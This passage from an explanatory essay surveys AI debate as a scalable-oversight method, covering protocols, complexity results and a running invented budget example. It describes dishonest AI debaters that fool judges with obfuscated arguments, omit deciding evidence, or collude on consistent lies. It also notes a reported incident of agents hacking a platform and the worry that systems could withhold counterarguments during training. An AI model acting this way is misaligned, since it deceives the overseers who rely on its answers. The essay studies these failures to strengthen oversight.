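# AI debate when the deciding evidence is rare, long or left out

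## What AI debate is, and three ways the deciding fact can escape the judge

AI debate is a method for checking the work of an AI system that knows more than whoever is checking it. Two AI systems argue against each other over a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which has the correct answer. Developers can use the verdict to accept or reject a single answer, or as the reward in training, so that a system learns to give answers that a judge will accept even after an opponent has argued against them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and later work builds on their version.

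Researchers call the underlying problem scalable oversight. Developers shape AI systems with feedback, and feedback is only as good as the supervisor's ability to tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues describe increasing levels of difficulty. A person can label a photograph, so a system can learn to do it by imitation. Hardly anyone could steer a robot through a backflip joint by joint, but people can recognise a good backflip, so a system can learn from their judgements. In harder tasks, the supervisor can neither do the work nor see what is wrong with it. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a big report on public policy or scientific experiments, which a supervisor who doesn't understand the science has no good way to improve or correct. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if supervisors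 reward such work for seeming right, training may produce models that merely sound truthful.

In an invented example, a health ministry asks an AI system whether a vaccination programme fits a budget of 100 million euros. The system produces a 400-page report concluding that the ministry can afford the programme, with a cost table of 4,096 entries that add up to 96 million. The table has one error. It lists a regional warehouse at 0.9 million instead of 9 million, so the true total is 104.1 million and the programme exceeds the budget. The official who has to approve the report has one afternoon to review it.

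Real supervisors already face worse. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators had to make sense of about 1,300 transcripts from an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. The investigators delegated much of the reading to other AI agents, and it took them some time to catch some of these agents' errors. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) conclude from the episode that models will have to oversee other models.

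### The game

In the 2018 game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and names a winner, following an instruction such as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing". The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but decided against it because the two systems could then agree on a consistent set of lies and both be rewarded. After training, the system can give its opening answer without running the debate, in the hope that an answer prepared for attack is true.

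Whether debate works then depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper offers some reasons to believe this, but treats it as an empirical question for each setting.

Their example is a dispute about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to her side. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back. Stopping one statement earlier would have led the judge to the wrong choice. The debate should end when one side resigns because it has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

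A debate follows one line through the tree of possible arguments, so most of what anyone could say about the two places never comes up. A debater who switches lines loses. If Alice decides halfway through that she prefers Hawaii, she loses because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. The best opening move in Go also depends on an enormous tree of continuations. No novice could survey that tree, but a novice can count the score at the end of a single game between two strong players, and that score is evidence about the whole tree.

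This efficiency depends on a rule that people used to ordinary debates may find odd. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in just *one* of the opponent's arguments, however many others remain unrefuted. A judge moved by one argument may still want to side with it after seeing a weaker one refuted, so Irving and colleagues thought that judges might need explicit instruction on the rule. The rule also works badly when a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence. They suggest that debaters then state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated it.

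### How the dispute shrinks

The argument for debate is that the debaters search for the error so the judge doesn't have to. In the ministry's case, call the system that defends the report the proposer and its opponent the critic. (The theory papers usually call them Alice and Bob.) The critic says that the total of 96 million is false. The proposer must then give two subtotals, one for the first 2,048 entries and one for the rest. These have to add up to 96 million, or the judge will see the mistake. But the true figures add up to 104.1 million, so at least one subtotal is false. The critic names a false one, and the proposer has to split that half in two. After twelve rounds, the dispute is down to a single entry, the warehouse, listed at 0.9 million. The judge asks for the invoice, reads 9 million, and gives the verdict to the critic.

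So the judge has done twelve additions and read one invoice. If the total had been right, an honest proposer would have won, because every subtotal would have been true and any challenge from the critic would have led to an entry that matched its invoice.

The original version uses a much harder sum, the number of primes below 2ⁿ. For n = 100, nobody can check the candidates one by one, but a debate narrows the full range to one disputed number in a hundred halvings, and testing one number is quick. The same method works for a long simulation, where the proposer states the situation at the midpoint and the critic says which half contains the error. It fails if the simulation involves chance, because a dishonest proposer can pick "random" outcomes that are each plausible but almost impossible together. Irving and colleagues left that problem open.

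They also put the argument in terms of complexity theory, with the judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length). With a single adviser who supplies a proof x, this judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some x makes the judge accept the claim q. These questions make up the class NP. If a critic replies with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that the proposer has a statement that wins whatever the critic answers. Each further statement adds another quantifier. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy, since no trainable system will play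 perfectly over all of PSPACE.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge has to read. In one of their protocols, the proposer first writes down every step of a computation, and the critic then points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a computation with s elementary steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits: log₂ s to identify the step, one for the disputed value and two for its inputs. For about a million steps (2²⁰), that is at most 23 bits.

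### What the argument takes for granted

Those proofs assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and their results depend heavily on that assumption. In the ministry's case, the critic knew which subtotal was false, but the judge, who knew what an invoice was, believed the invoice.

According to the online essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the crux is roughly that a debater's gain from calling out a lie depends on how hard the lie is to find and how easily the judge recognises the argument against it. A reply to the essay gives a stricter version. There must be a way to break the question into steps such that the judge can check each one, taking the answers below it as given, and the debaters must be strong enough to find that breakdown, though the judge need not be. Debate therefore assumes that the honest debater can find the deciding point and that the judge will recognise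 it when shown it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue from debate training that a system is safe, and its key assumptions include ones closely related to both of these.

Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. The other answers that it follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge knows hardly any of the words, but the debaters may be able to narrow the dispute to an inference that the judge can check by its form alone: if a thing of this kind is always unique, and this is a thing of that kind, then this is unique. Because the first debater said this was the *first* mistake, it can't go on to reject earlier statements too. Irving and colleagues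 expected readers to be uneasy about this, and they were uneasy too. It isn't obvious that people are good at checking logic full of words they don't understand, or that they can follow a hundred statements when they can hold only three in mind at a time.

### Rare, long and left out

Decisive evidence is a fact, passage or step that would settle the question for a judge who saw and understood it. In the ministry's case, it is whatever shows that the warehouse costs 9 million. Small changes to the story would be enough to keep that evidence from the judge.

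The deciding fact can be **rare**. If the invoices are available, a critic that reads quickly could check all 4,096 entries. But suppose each entry comes from a cost model that takes an hour to rerun, and the critic has forty hours. If it picks entries at random, it has about a one per cent chance of checking the warehouse entry. It may strongly suspect an error, because the total looks low compared with similar programmes, but not know which of two subtotals is false. The halving then goes wrong at the first step. In the worst form, which theorists call an obfuscated argument, neither debater can find the error with the computing power available.

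The deciding evidence can be **long**. The critic knows what the warehouse costs but cannot show it, because the proof is spread across a contract with eleven amendments and three hundred pages of delivery notes. The rules allow only a few hundred words, so the judge hears one debater say 0.9 and the other say 9 without seeing the evidence that would settle it.

Irving and colleagues proposed that debaters reveal small pieces of any material too big to show, provided that nobody can fake the pieces. Their one machine experiment did this with single pixels of handwritten digits. They also doubted that many arguments are irreducibly long. Most are long because they cover many branches, and a debate needs only one; a long chain of steps can be split at its midpoint. Perhaps the delivery notes could be halved as neatly as the cost table was, but the debaters would need a way of naming subsets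 of the notes that the judge can follow. Even a plain average over a large data set takes a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of its size. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether zooming in on one piece gives the right verdict when the point lies in the way many pieces affect one another. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) builds a formal model of debates and analyses those with a limit on the judge's information bandwidth as a separate class.

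A debater can honestly argue that nobody could settle the question within the length limit, and the judge should reward that argument if it holds up. But if pleading ignorance always wins, the debate is useless. The opposite error, which is harder to notice, occurs when a debater should have admitted ignorance but its opponent can't win by pointing that out.

Finally, the evidence can be **left out**. Suppose the warehouse invoice does read 0.9 million, but a week later the supplier sent a letter correcting a misplaced decimal point, and only the proposer has the letter. Even if the critic suspects the warehouse and steers all twelve rounds towards it, the entry matches the invoice, so the proposer wins by not mentioning the letter. Halving tests only what the proposer has presented. More computing power helps a critic find a wrong figure, and a longer debate helps it show that the figure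 is wrong, but neither reveals the letter.

If both debaters had the letter, the zero-sum reward should lead the critic to reveal it, because the critic wins when the proposer loses. A debater can gain by staying silent when it knows something the other doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations (the numbers a network computes on its way to an output). They expect this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute. A critic might also have the letter and withhold it. Buhl and colleagues worry that systems could avoid certain good counterarguments throughout training to keep people from learning of them, and they concede that nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

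### Accuracy, conviction and calibration

Omission is much easier without a critic, as in consultancy, the usual comparison for debate. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a worst case of training on human feedback. A single expert argues for one of two answers, the correct one half the time, while the judge asks questions. When they ran it with human experts, 52% of the judges' mistakes involved a failure to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In the debates they ran alongside, the most frequent problem, present in 46% of mistakes, was that the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed. These percentages rest on only about 25 mistakes in each format, but they fit the argument so far that an opponent does a good deal to prevent omission if it is skilled.

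*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also resembles ordinary use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. The resemblance is imperfect because ordinary models are not instructed to argue for a falsehood half the time. That instruction handicaps consultancy, so a win for debate is less impressive in experiments that include it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) drops the instruction.

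Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer. Accuracy alone can mislead, since a judge may have known the answer before the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore ask judges for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after the debate. The confidence measures conviction, which is how strongly the judge believes the verdict, whether or not it is correct. Calibration is how closely conviction matches accuracy. A well-calibrated judge is right on 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence.

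The two judges in this invented table reach the same verdicts on five reports and differ only in how sure they are.

| Report | Correct answer | Verdict of both judges | Judge A's confidence | Judge B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | sound | 95% | 65% |
| 2 | flawed | flawed | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | flawed | **sound** | **95%** | 60% |
| 4 | sound | sound | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | flawed | **sound** | **95%** | 55% |

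Both are right three times out of five, an accuracy of 60%. Judge B's average confidence is also 60%. Judge A's is 94%, and on reports 3 and 5 judge A is nearly certain of something false. (Five verdicts would be far too few to measure calibration in practice.)

Michael and colleagues scored their judges in a way that penalises this. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they placed on the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Ignoring that penalty, a judge who always says 50% scores −1 per verdict, while judge B would average about −0.91 and judge A about −1.79. Judge A therefore does considerably worse than a judge who always says 50%, despite being right more than half the time.

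Judge B's mistakes are less harmful to anyone who acts on the verdicts, because a confidence of 55% is a reason to look again. Irving and colleagues similarly consider it fine for a debate to end in honest ignorance, but potentially disastrous for one to end in a successful lie. Judges in the human debates of 2023 were fairly well calibrated overall, but when they were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. Debaters in that study earned the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their side, so in the other 12% of those verdicts the dishonest debater got close to the maximum score.

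## Theory: finding a rare false step in a long argument

Early theory assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so the critic could find a single false step among a million.

### What unlimited debaters can settle

With perfect play, debate settles every question in PSPACE, the class that Irving and colleagues used in their comparison with complexity theory. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A computer could find out by playing through every possible game in turn, erasing each one from memory before starting the next. It would need memory for only one game at a time but an impractical amount of time, whereas two perfect players would settle the question in a single game.

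Short debates before a quick judge can't settle anything outside PSPACE, because a computer with modest memory could play through every possible debate about a question.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted system can convince a quick judge of any true claim in PSPACE, without a second debater. But his method needs every step of the computation as explicit mathematics. In many tasks that need oversight, some steps are questions for a person, such as whether a contract clause is ambiguous, and nobody can write out the program that produces the person's answer. Theorists therefore model the person as an oracle, which returns answers without showing how it got them. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that the debate result still holds when the computation consults an oracle, while Shamir's does not.

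### How little the judge has to read

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured the judge's effort by debate query complexity. For a yes-or-no question, this is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and transcript combined, to always reach the right verdict as long as one debater plays honestly. The transcript can be any length.

Suppose the question is whether a string of 2²⁰ bits (about a million) contains an odd number of ones. A circuit can compute the answer with 2²⁰ − 1 gates, each of which outputs whether its two inputs differ. If the proposer writes out every gate's output and the final answer is false, at least one gate's output must be wrong for its stated inputs, because correct steps from the true string can't lead to a false answer. The critic points to that gate, and the judge reads at most 23 bits, by the bound of log₂ s + 3.

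The judge can't read many fewer bits than this. Each bit read can send the judge to one of two places next, so a judge who reads 20 bits can look at no more than 2²⁰ − 1 different places over all possible debates. The answer depends on all 2²⁰ bits in the string, so 20 readings aren't enough, and the minimum is between 21 and 23. In general, a question that depends on all n bits of its input needs more than log₂ n readings. Picking places at random hardly helps, because a judge who does so and is allowed to be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 readings.

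Debaters can apply the same method to the judge's work. If evaluating a transcript would take a long computation, the proposer writes out that computation too, and the critic points to one step in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the questions a judge can decide with a number of readings proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra advice for each input length. So if a short debate can settle a question with a quick judge, some debate can also settle it with a judge who reads very little.

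They also explain that nobody is likely to find many exceptions soon, because proving that some question in NP needs log₂ n + 6 readings would also prove that it needs a circuit of at least 8n gates. The best comparable bound they knew of was about 5n.

In the example, 20 of the 23 bits are the address of the false gate, and the critic supplies that address. A critic that doesn't know it has to guess, and will be right about once in a million debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume throughout that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and leave open whether their figures hold without that assumption.

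### Obfuscated arguments

Much of the trouble with limited debaters was already clear from *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), which reported on debates with people as both debaters and judges. The researchers had fixed several weaknesses in the original rules, but they had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are too long to search and contain a few false steps that neither debater can locate.

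The first illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number has smaller prime factors, without finding them. The dishonest proposer argues that it has none. It claims that there is no factor below some number X and none above X, and it picks X so that the critic has no idea which claim to doubt. At least one of the claims is false, but if the critic attacks a range that contains no factor, the proposer is defending a true claim from then on, and wins. A critic that could always tell which half to attack would find a factor after about a thousand halvings, and RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to factor such numbers.

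Barnes and Christiano didn't think this argument would cause much trouble. It looks odd, and the honest debater could perhaps explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They worried more about their physics debates, on topics such as icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and they saw no obvious difference between these arguments and honest ones.

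They also give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose, in the ministry's case, that both debaters know the vaccination programme exceeds its budget, and the proposer wants to defend the claim that it doesn't. It picks some statement A that both consider about 50% likely, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, the programme fits the budget.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic an "if" claim counts as true whenever the part after "if" is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because the programme does not fit the budget. The critic can't tell which to attack without knowing whether A is true. The proposer then defends each claim in the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, still only one of them is false, and the critic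 has no reason to suspect any of them more than the rest.

The honest critic can truthfully say that there must be an error somewhere, but this doesn't win the debate, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. Imagine two arguments of 1,000 steps, one sound and the other with a single false step that nobody can find. If the judge checks ten steps at random, all ten will hold in the sound argument, and there is a 99% chance that all ten will hold in the flawed one, so the judge learns almost nothing from the check. If the judge accepts the critic's objection, no long argument can succeed, however sound it is, but if the judge rejects it, a dishonest proposer can get any conclusion accepted by making the argument long enough. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

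The critic can sometimes convince the judge that the proposer's kind of argument deserves suspicion. But an expert's suspicion may come from having seen hundreds of similar problems, which is hard to turn into steps that a layperson can check. Honest arguments can also look almost as suspect to the judge, because an honest debater often has to replace its own shortcuts with a long chain of small steps that the judge can follow, and an error in any of them could invalidate the argument.

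Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough to stay correct unless it has *many* flaws. In complexity terms, this is much weaker than their result for debaters with unlimited computing power, where one of their improvements to the rules had extended debate's reach from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE. With limited debaters, debate reaches only MA, roughly the claims that have a full proof of manageable length that can be checked quickly. They also believed that many important decisions have no argument that is short or robust enough.

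### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which the proposer must write out the entire argument, in steps small enough for a person to check, before the critic attacks any of it. The critic then points to one step, and people judge only that step.

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more time than carrying out the argument once would take. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. If the argument is a long legal contract, for example, the human rater sees only a fixed number of its sentences. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because a dishonest proposer commits to every step in writing and an honest critic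 can check them all.

The protocol also has a version for judgements on which people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to combine all the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The proposer excludes one study because its methods have a clear flaw, and has to state how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If the critic objects, a group of raters looks at that study only. The proposer wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw, and the critic wins if the share is clearly different.

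Small misstatements of such probabilities could add up over a long argument. Theorists handle this by assuming that if every individual judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K points. The number of judgements the protocol needs grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which for a million steps is a thousand. Even at K = 1, the constants in the published protocol are large enough to require millions of human judgements on the disputed step, though a practical version could presumably manage with far fewer.

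The larger burden is writing out the argument. A software developer would have to document how and why each piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. The honest critic still has to go through the document to find the false step. In the ministry's case, each entry takes an hour to check, so the critic would need 4,096 hours but has only forty. The protocol removes obfuscation by ruling out any argument that the debaters can't write and check in full.

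### Asking the critic for probabilities

Halving was attractive because nobody had to write out everything. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol that goes back to narrowing the dispute step by step, but gives the critic a different job. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out the corrected theory. (Their earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed.)

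The proposer again breaks its claim into smaller ones. The critic only gives probabilities for these claims, including how they depend on one another, and no longer has to say which is false. The proposer then chooses where the debate goes next. It picks a claim for which it thinks the critic's probability is wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low. It gets a reward in proportion to the size of the error, but a penalty if it gets the direction wrong. In later rounds, the proposer breaks up the chosen claim, and the critic's new probabilities are compared with its old one. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces this comparison.

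Suppose that a conclusion needs ten claims to be true and that one is false, but neither debater knows which and each is equally likely to be the false one. The critic gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each claim 90%. If the proposer picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, it is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time. One time in ten, it has picked the false claim and loses 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. "There is an error somewhere, but I don't know where" is therefore a good answer for the critic here, although it was a losing one in the older protocols.

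A dishonest critic can say the same about ten claims that are all true. The proposer then gains 0.1 whichever claim it picks. By spreading one large lie over ten small ones, the critic receives a penalty of only 0.1 for being completely wrong about the conclusion.

To deal with this, the protocol needs stability, the property that a conclusion does not flip when a few of its supporting claims are wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each supporting claim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times ε. If a conclusion needs all ten of its claims, ρ is 10, because an error of a tenth in each is enough to overturn it. When ρ is low, the critic can't be badly wrong about the conclusion without also being noticeably wrong about some of the claims. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest proposer gains more when it catches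 the critic than it lost in earlier rounds.

The theory guarantees that an honest proposer with a ρ-stable argument, if it can answer every question in the argument, will earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d rounds, whatever the critic does. It also guarantees that for every dishonest proposer there is a critic, with not much more computing power, that keeps the proposer's average reward close to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, so a proposer that always lies earns almost nothing. This limit doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest proposer gains nothing by presenting an unstable argument.

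The critic needs more computation than "not too much more computing power" suggests. Its work contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each step, because the critic has to describe all possible combinations of true and false. This factor is 512 for three claims, about a billion for ten, and a ninety-digit number for 99, so each step has to contain only a few claims.

The guarantee against lying also holds only on average over many questions. For any fixed proposer strategy, some critic will beat it, but a different proposer may need a different critic. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds. The proof shows only that a suitable critic exists. The procedure for constructing it needs the correct answer at every step, and having those answers would make the debate unnecessary. Developers would have to hope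 that ordinary training produces such a critic and that it doesn't hold back objections it could make.

### Ninety-nine papers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for the same class of problems with stronger guarantees and simpler rules. In its main example, an AI agent has carried out a social science research project and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if a majority of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

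The proposer goes through the papers and says that two thirds of them, 66, support the assumption. If the claim is false, the true number is at most 49, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are false. The critic doesn't need to know which. It picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of catching a lie. (Li and colleagues calculate with shares instead of whole papers. At least a sixth of all entries must be false, and a sixth divided by two thirds is a quarter.)

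If the proposer says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, a single bad paper among the 50 can overturn the majority. The critic would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new rules, the proposer loses as soon as the critic shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on individual papers, so the critic doesn't have to check them all.

The chance of a catch depends on the size of the majority that the proposer claims:

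| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest false entries if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a false entry | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is the fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the theory of query complexity. It is defined for any rule that combines claims into a conclusion, not just majorities. A set of claims is *sensitive* if reversing all of them together would reverse the conclusion. Suppose each claim has a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets these conditions.

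For 66 papers, any 17 form a sensitive set. A weight of 1/17 on each paper is enough, so the sensitivity is the total weight, 66/17, or about 3.9. If a conclusion needs every one of n claims to be true, each claim is a sensitive set on its own and needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the sensitivity equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate.

The weights also tell the critic how to search. If it picks claims with probabilities in proportion to their weights, and the conclusion is false, then its chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ. The whole protocol runs as follows:

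1. The proposer breaks its claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If these answers don't add up to its original claim, it loses.
2. The critic calculates the sensitivity. If it's above a limit ρ set in advance, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise the critic picks one of the smaller claims at random, according to the weights, and the proposer has to defend that one in the same way.
4. After an agreed number of levels, a person judges the claim that is left.

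Suppose there are three levels. Whether a paper counts depends on a majority of 99 checks of its data and methods, and each check depends on a majority of 99 questions that a person can answer directly. The proposer claims a two-thirds majority every time. If the proposer's original claim is false, the critic has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false claim at each level, and so at least a 1/64 chance of reaching a false answer at the bottom.

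One debate will therefore usually miss the lie. But an honest proposer with a suitable argument never loses a run, so one loss exposes a dishonest proposer, assuming the human judge makes no mistakes (a separate problem). About 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching the lie. That takes 190 human judgements, compared with 99³, or 970,299, to check everything at the lowest level of the argument.

The number of runs still grows quickly with depth. With ten levels instead of three, the chance per run drops to about one in a million, so reaching the same 95% would take about three million runs. That is far fewer than the almost 10²⁰ answers needed to check everything, but three million judgements is still a lot of supervision.

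The critic's task is much easier than in prover-estimator debate, because the critic needs to understand how the argument fits together but not whether any of the claims are true. A single search method works against every dishonest proposer, and it works on each individual question rather than on average. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice for either debater whatever the other does, so Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable. A step with 99 claims is also manageable, at least for a majority vote, where the weights are easy to work out.

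### Why a cleverer search won't help

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. For the proof, they combine the judge and an honest critic into one checker, which sees the whole tree of claims from the start and can ask the proposer anything. But nobody knows what a person would say about a claim at the bottom of the tree until someone asks them.

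Suppose the proposer's conclusion is true, and the checker asks m questions, covering some claims at the bottom of the tree more often than others. If the tree has d levels and every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then some set of answers would reverse the conclusion if changed, and the checker asks about at least one of them with a probability of at most m/ρ^d. In a second case, exactly those answers are different, so the conclusion is false, but the proposer behaves just as before. Until the checker asks about one of those answers, it sees the same thing in both cases and can't tell whether the conclusion is true.

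A checker with an error rate of at most ε therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgements. For a sensitivity of 4, three levels and an error rate of 5%, that is 58. The protocol uses 190, so an improved version could reduce the number by at most a factor of about three.

Chen and colleagues run into the same limit when they try to remove the second debater and have a single AI system prove its claims to the judge. They explain that this can't work for every computation that consults a person, because if the result depends on all of the person's answers being right, the judge has to check all of them. It does work for computations they call robust, in which the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the answers change. The judge can then check a sample of the answers. If the tolerable fraction is 1%, the sample is on the order of a hundred questions, give or take factors that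 depend on the protocol.

They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against individual mistakes, but it doesn't help much if the result depends on one item. If five people look at each of the ministry's 4,096 entries, the judge has 20,480 answers, and the three that form a majority on the warehouse entry still determine whether the programme fits the budget.

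The other way out is to open the black box. Shamir's theorem relies on access to the actual program behind each step, and Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could have such access to human judgement. Something weaker might be enough. In a protocol by Chen and colleagues, the judge needs only one question, provided that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, a kind of formula so regular that its values at different points constrain one another. They regard this as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Databases can be converted into this form, but neither paper offers evidence that people's judgements have any comparable regularity.

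### Questions that hang on one fact

These protocols reject arguments like the ministry's report. Its conclusion holds only if all 4,096 entries are right, or at least no large one is wrong. If the proposer presents the report as a list of claims that must all be true, the sensitivity is 4,096, so with a limit of 4, or even 100, the proposer loses before anyone checks an invoice.

It would lose in the same way if the report were correct and the warehouse really did cost 0.9 million, because the table would be just as sensitive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this type, so the official learns nothing about the budget from the loss. Buhl and colleagues treat the loss as no answer, which is safe because nobody accepts a false report, but not very useful if it happens on a large share of the questions that matter. Barnes and Christiano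 had asked how to tell an honest argument of this kind from an obfuscated one. That problem remains unsolved, though the new rules stop both kinds from winning.

Raising the limit allows the report to qualify, but the critic then does no better than picking entries at random. At a limit of 4,096, its chance of success is one in 4,096 per run.

A rare error is easy to prove, however, once a debater has found it. The claim "this report is wrong, because the warehouse costs 9 million" rests on a single supporting claim. Its sensitivity is 1, and the judge only has to read the invoice. But the protocols can't establish that no such error exists, which is usually what a supervisor wants to know about a budget, a proof or a piece of software.

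A proposer can switch to a different argument from the one it started with, because it needs only one that is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. The system can supply overlapping tests instead of defending each line, with enough of them that the case for the change holds even if any one test turns out to be worthless. The ministry's system might compare its total with the costs of several dozen similar programmes. That argument would be weaker than a correct table, but a critic with forty hours could examine it.

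Li and colleagues and Brown-Cohen and colleagues both defend the restriction as reasonable in its own right, because a conclusion that depends on every step being right is suspect if each step relies on fuzzy human judgement. This is convincing for the 99 papers, since a 50 to 49 majority deserves little trust when some of the papers are probably wrong. It's less convincing for cost tables and mathematical proofs, which are supposed to depend on every line.

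For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handing the precise steps to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs completely, and keeping debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. They hope that all relevant problems fall into one of these two groups, but call that hope optimistic. The ministry's table doesn't fit comfortably into either group. A proof checker can't determine what a warehouse costs, and one entry is enough to break the budget. Unless the proposer finds a more robust argument, somebody has to spend the 4,096 hours or leave the question open.

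## Theory: when a debater leaves the deciding fact out

In the ministry's case, checking the cost table won't reveal a supplier's letter that only the proposer has. Whether the letter is disclosed depends on who has it and what they gain by showing it. Economists have studied this problem since around 1980, using models in which interested parties have facts that a listener can check. The parties can withhold those facts but can't lie about them.

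### What a sceptical judge can force

Suppose the ministry uses no critic and asks the proposer to document the cost of the warehouse. The judge knows that the proposer has a genuine document listing a cost of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 million, and that the proposer wants the cost to look low. A proposer whose figure is 1 million will show the document. Silence therefore implies a cost of at least 3 million, so a proposer whose figure is 3 million will also show it, to keep the judge from thinking the cost might be 5, 7 or 9 million. The same reasoning then applies to 5 and to 7. Only a proposer whose figure is 9 million gains nothing by showing the document, so the judge is right to infer from silence that the cost is 9 million.

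Economists call this unravelling, and it doesn't require an opponent. Milgrom (1981) gave one of the original versions in *Good News and Bad News*. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) conclude that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant facts and what the parties want.

The official in the letter story isn't well informed in this sense, because she doesn't know whether there is a letter. A proposer that has no letter can't prove it, so she can't treat every silence as a confession. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give the belief that a judge should hold after silence in such a case:

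belief after silence = [(1 − h) × prior + h × F × m] / (1 − h + h × F)

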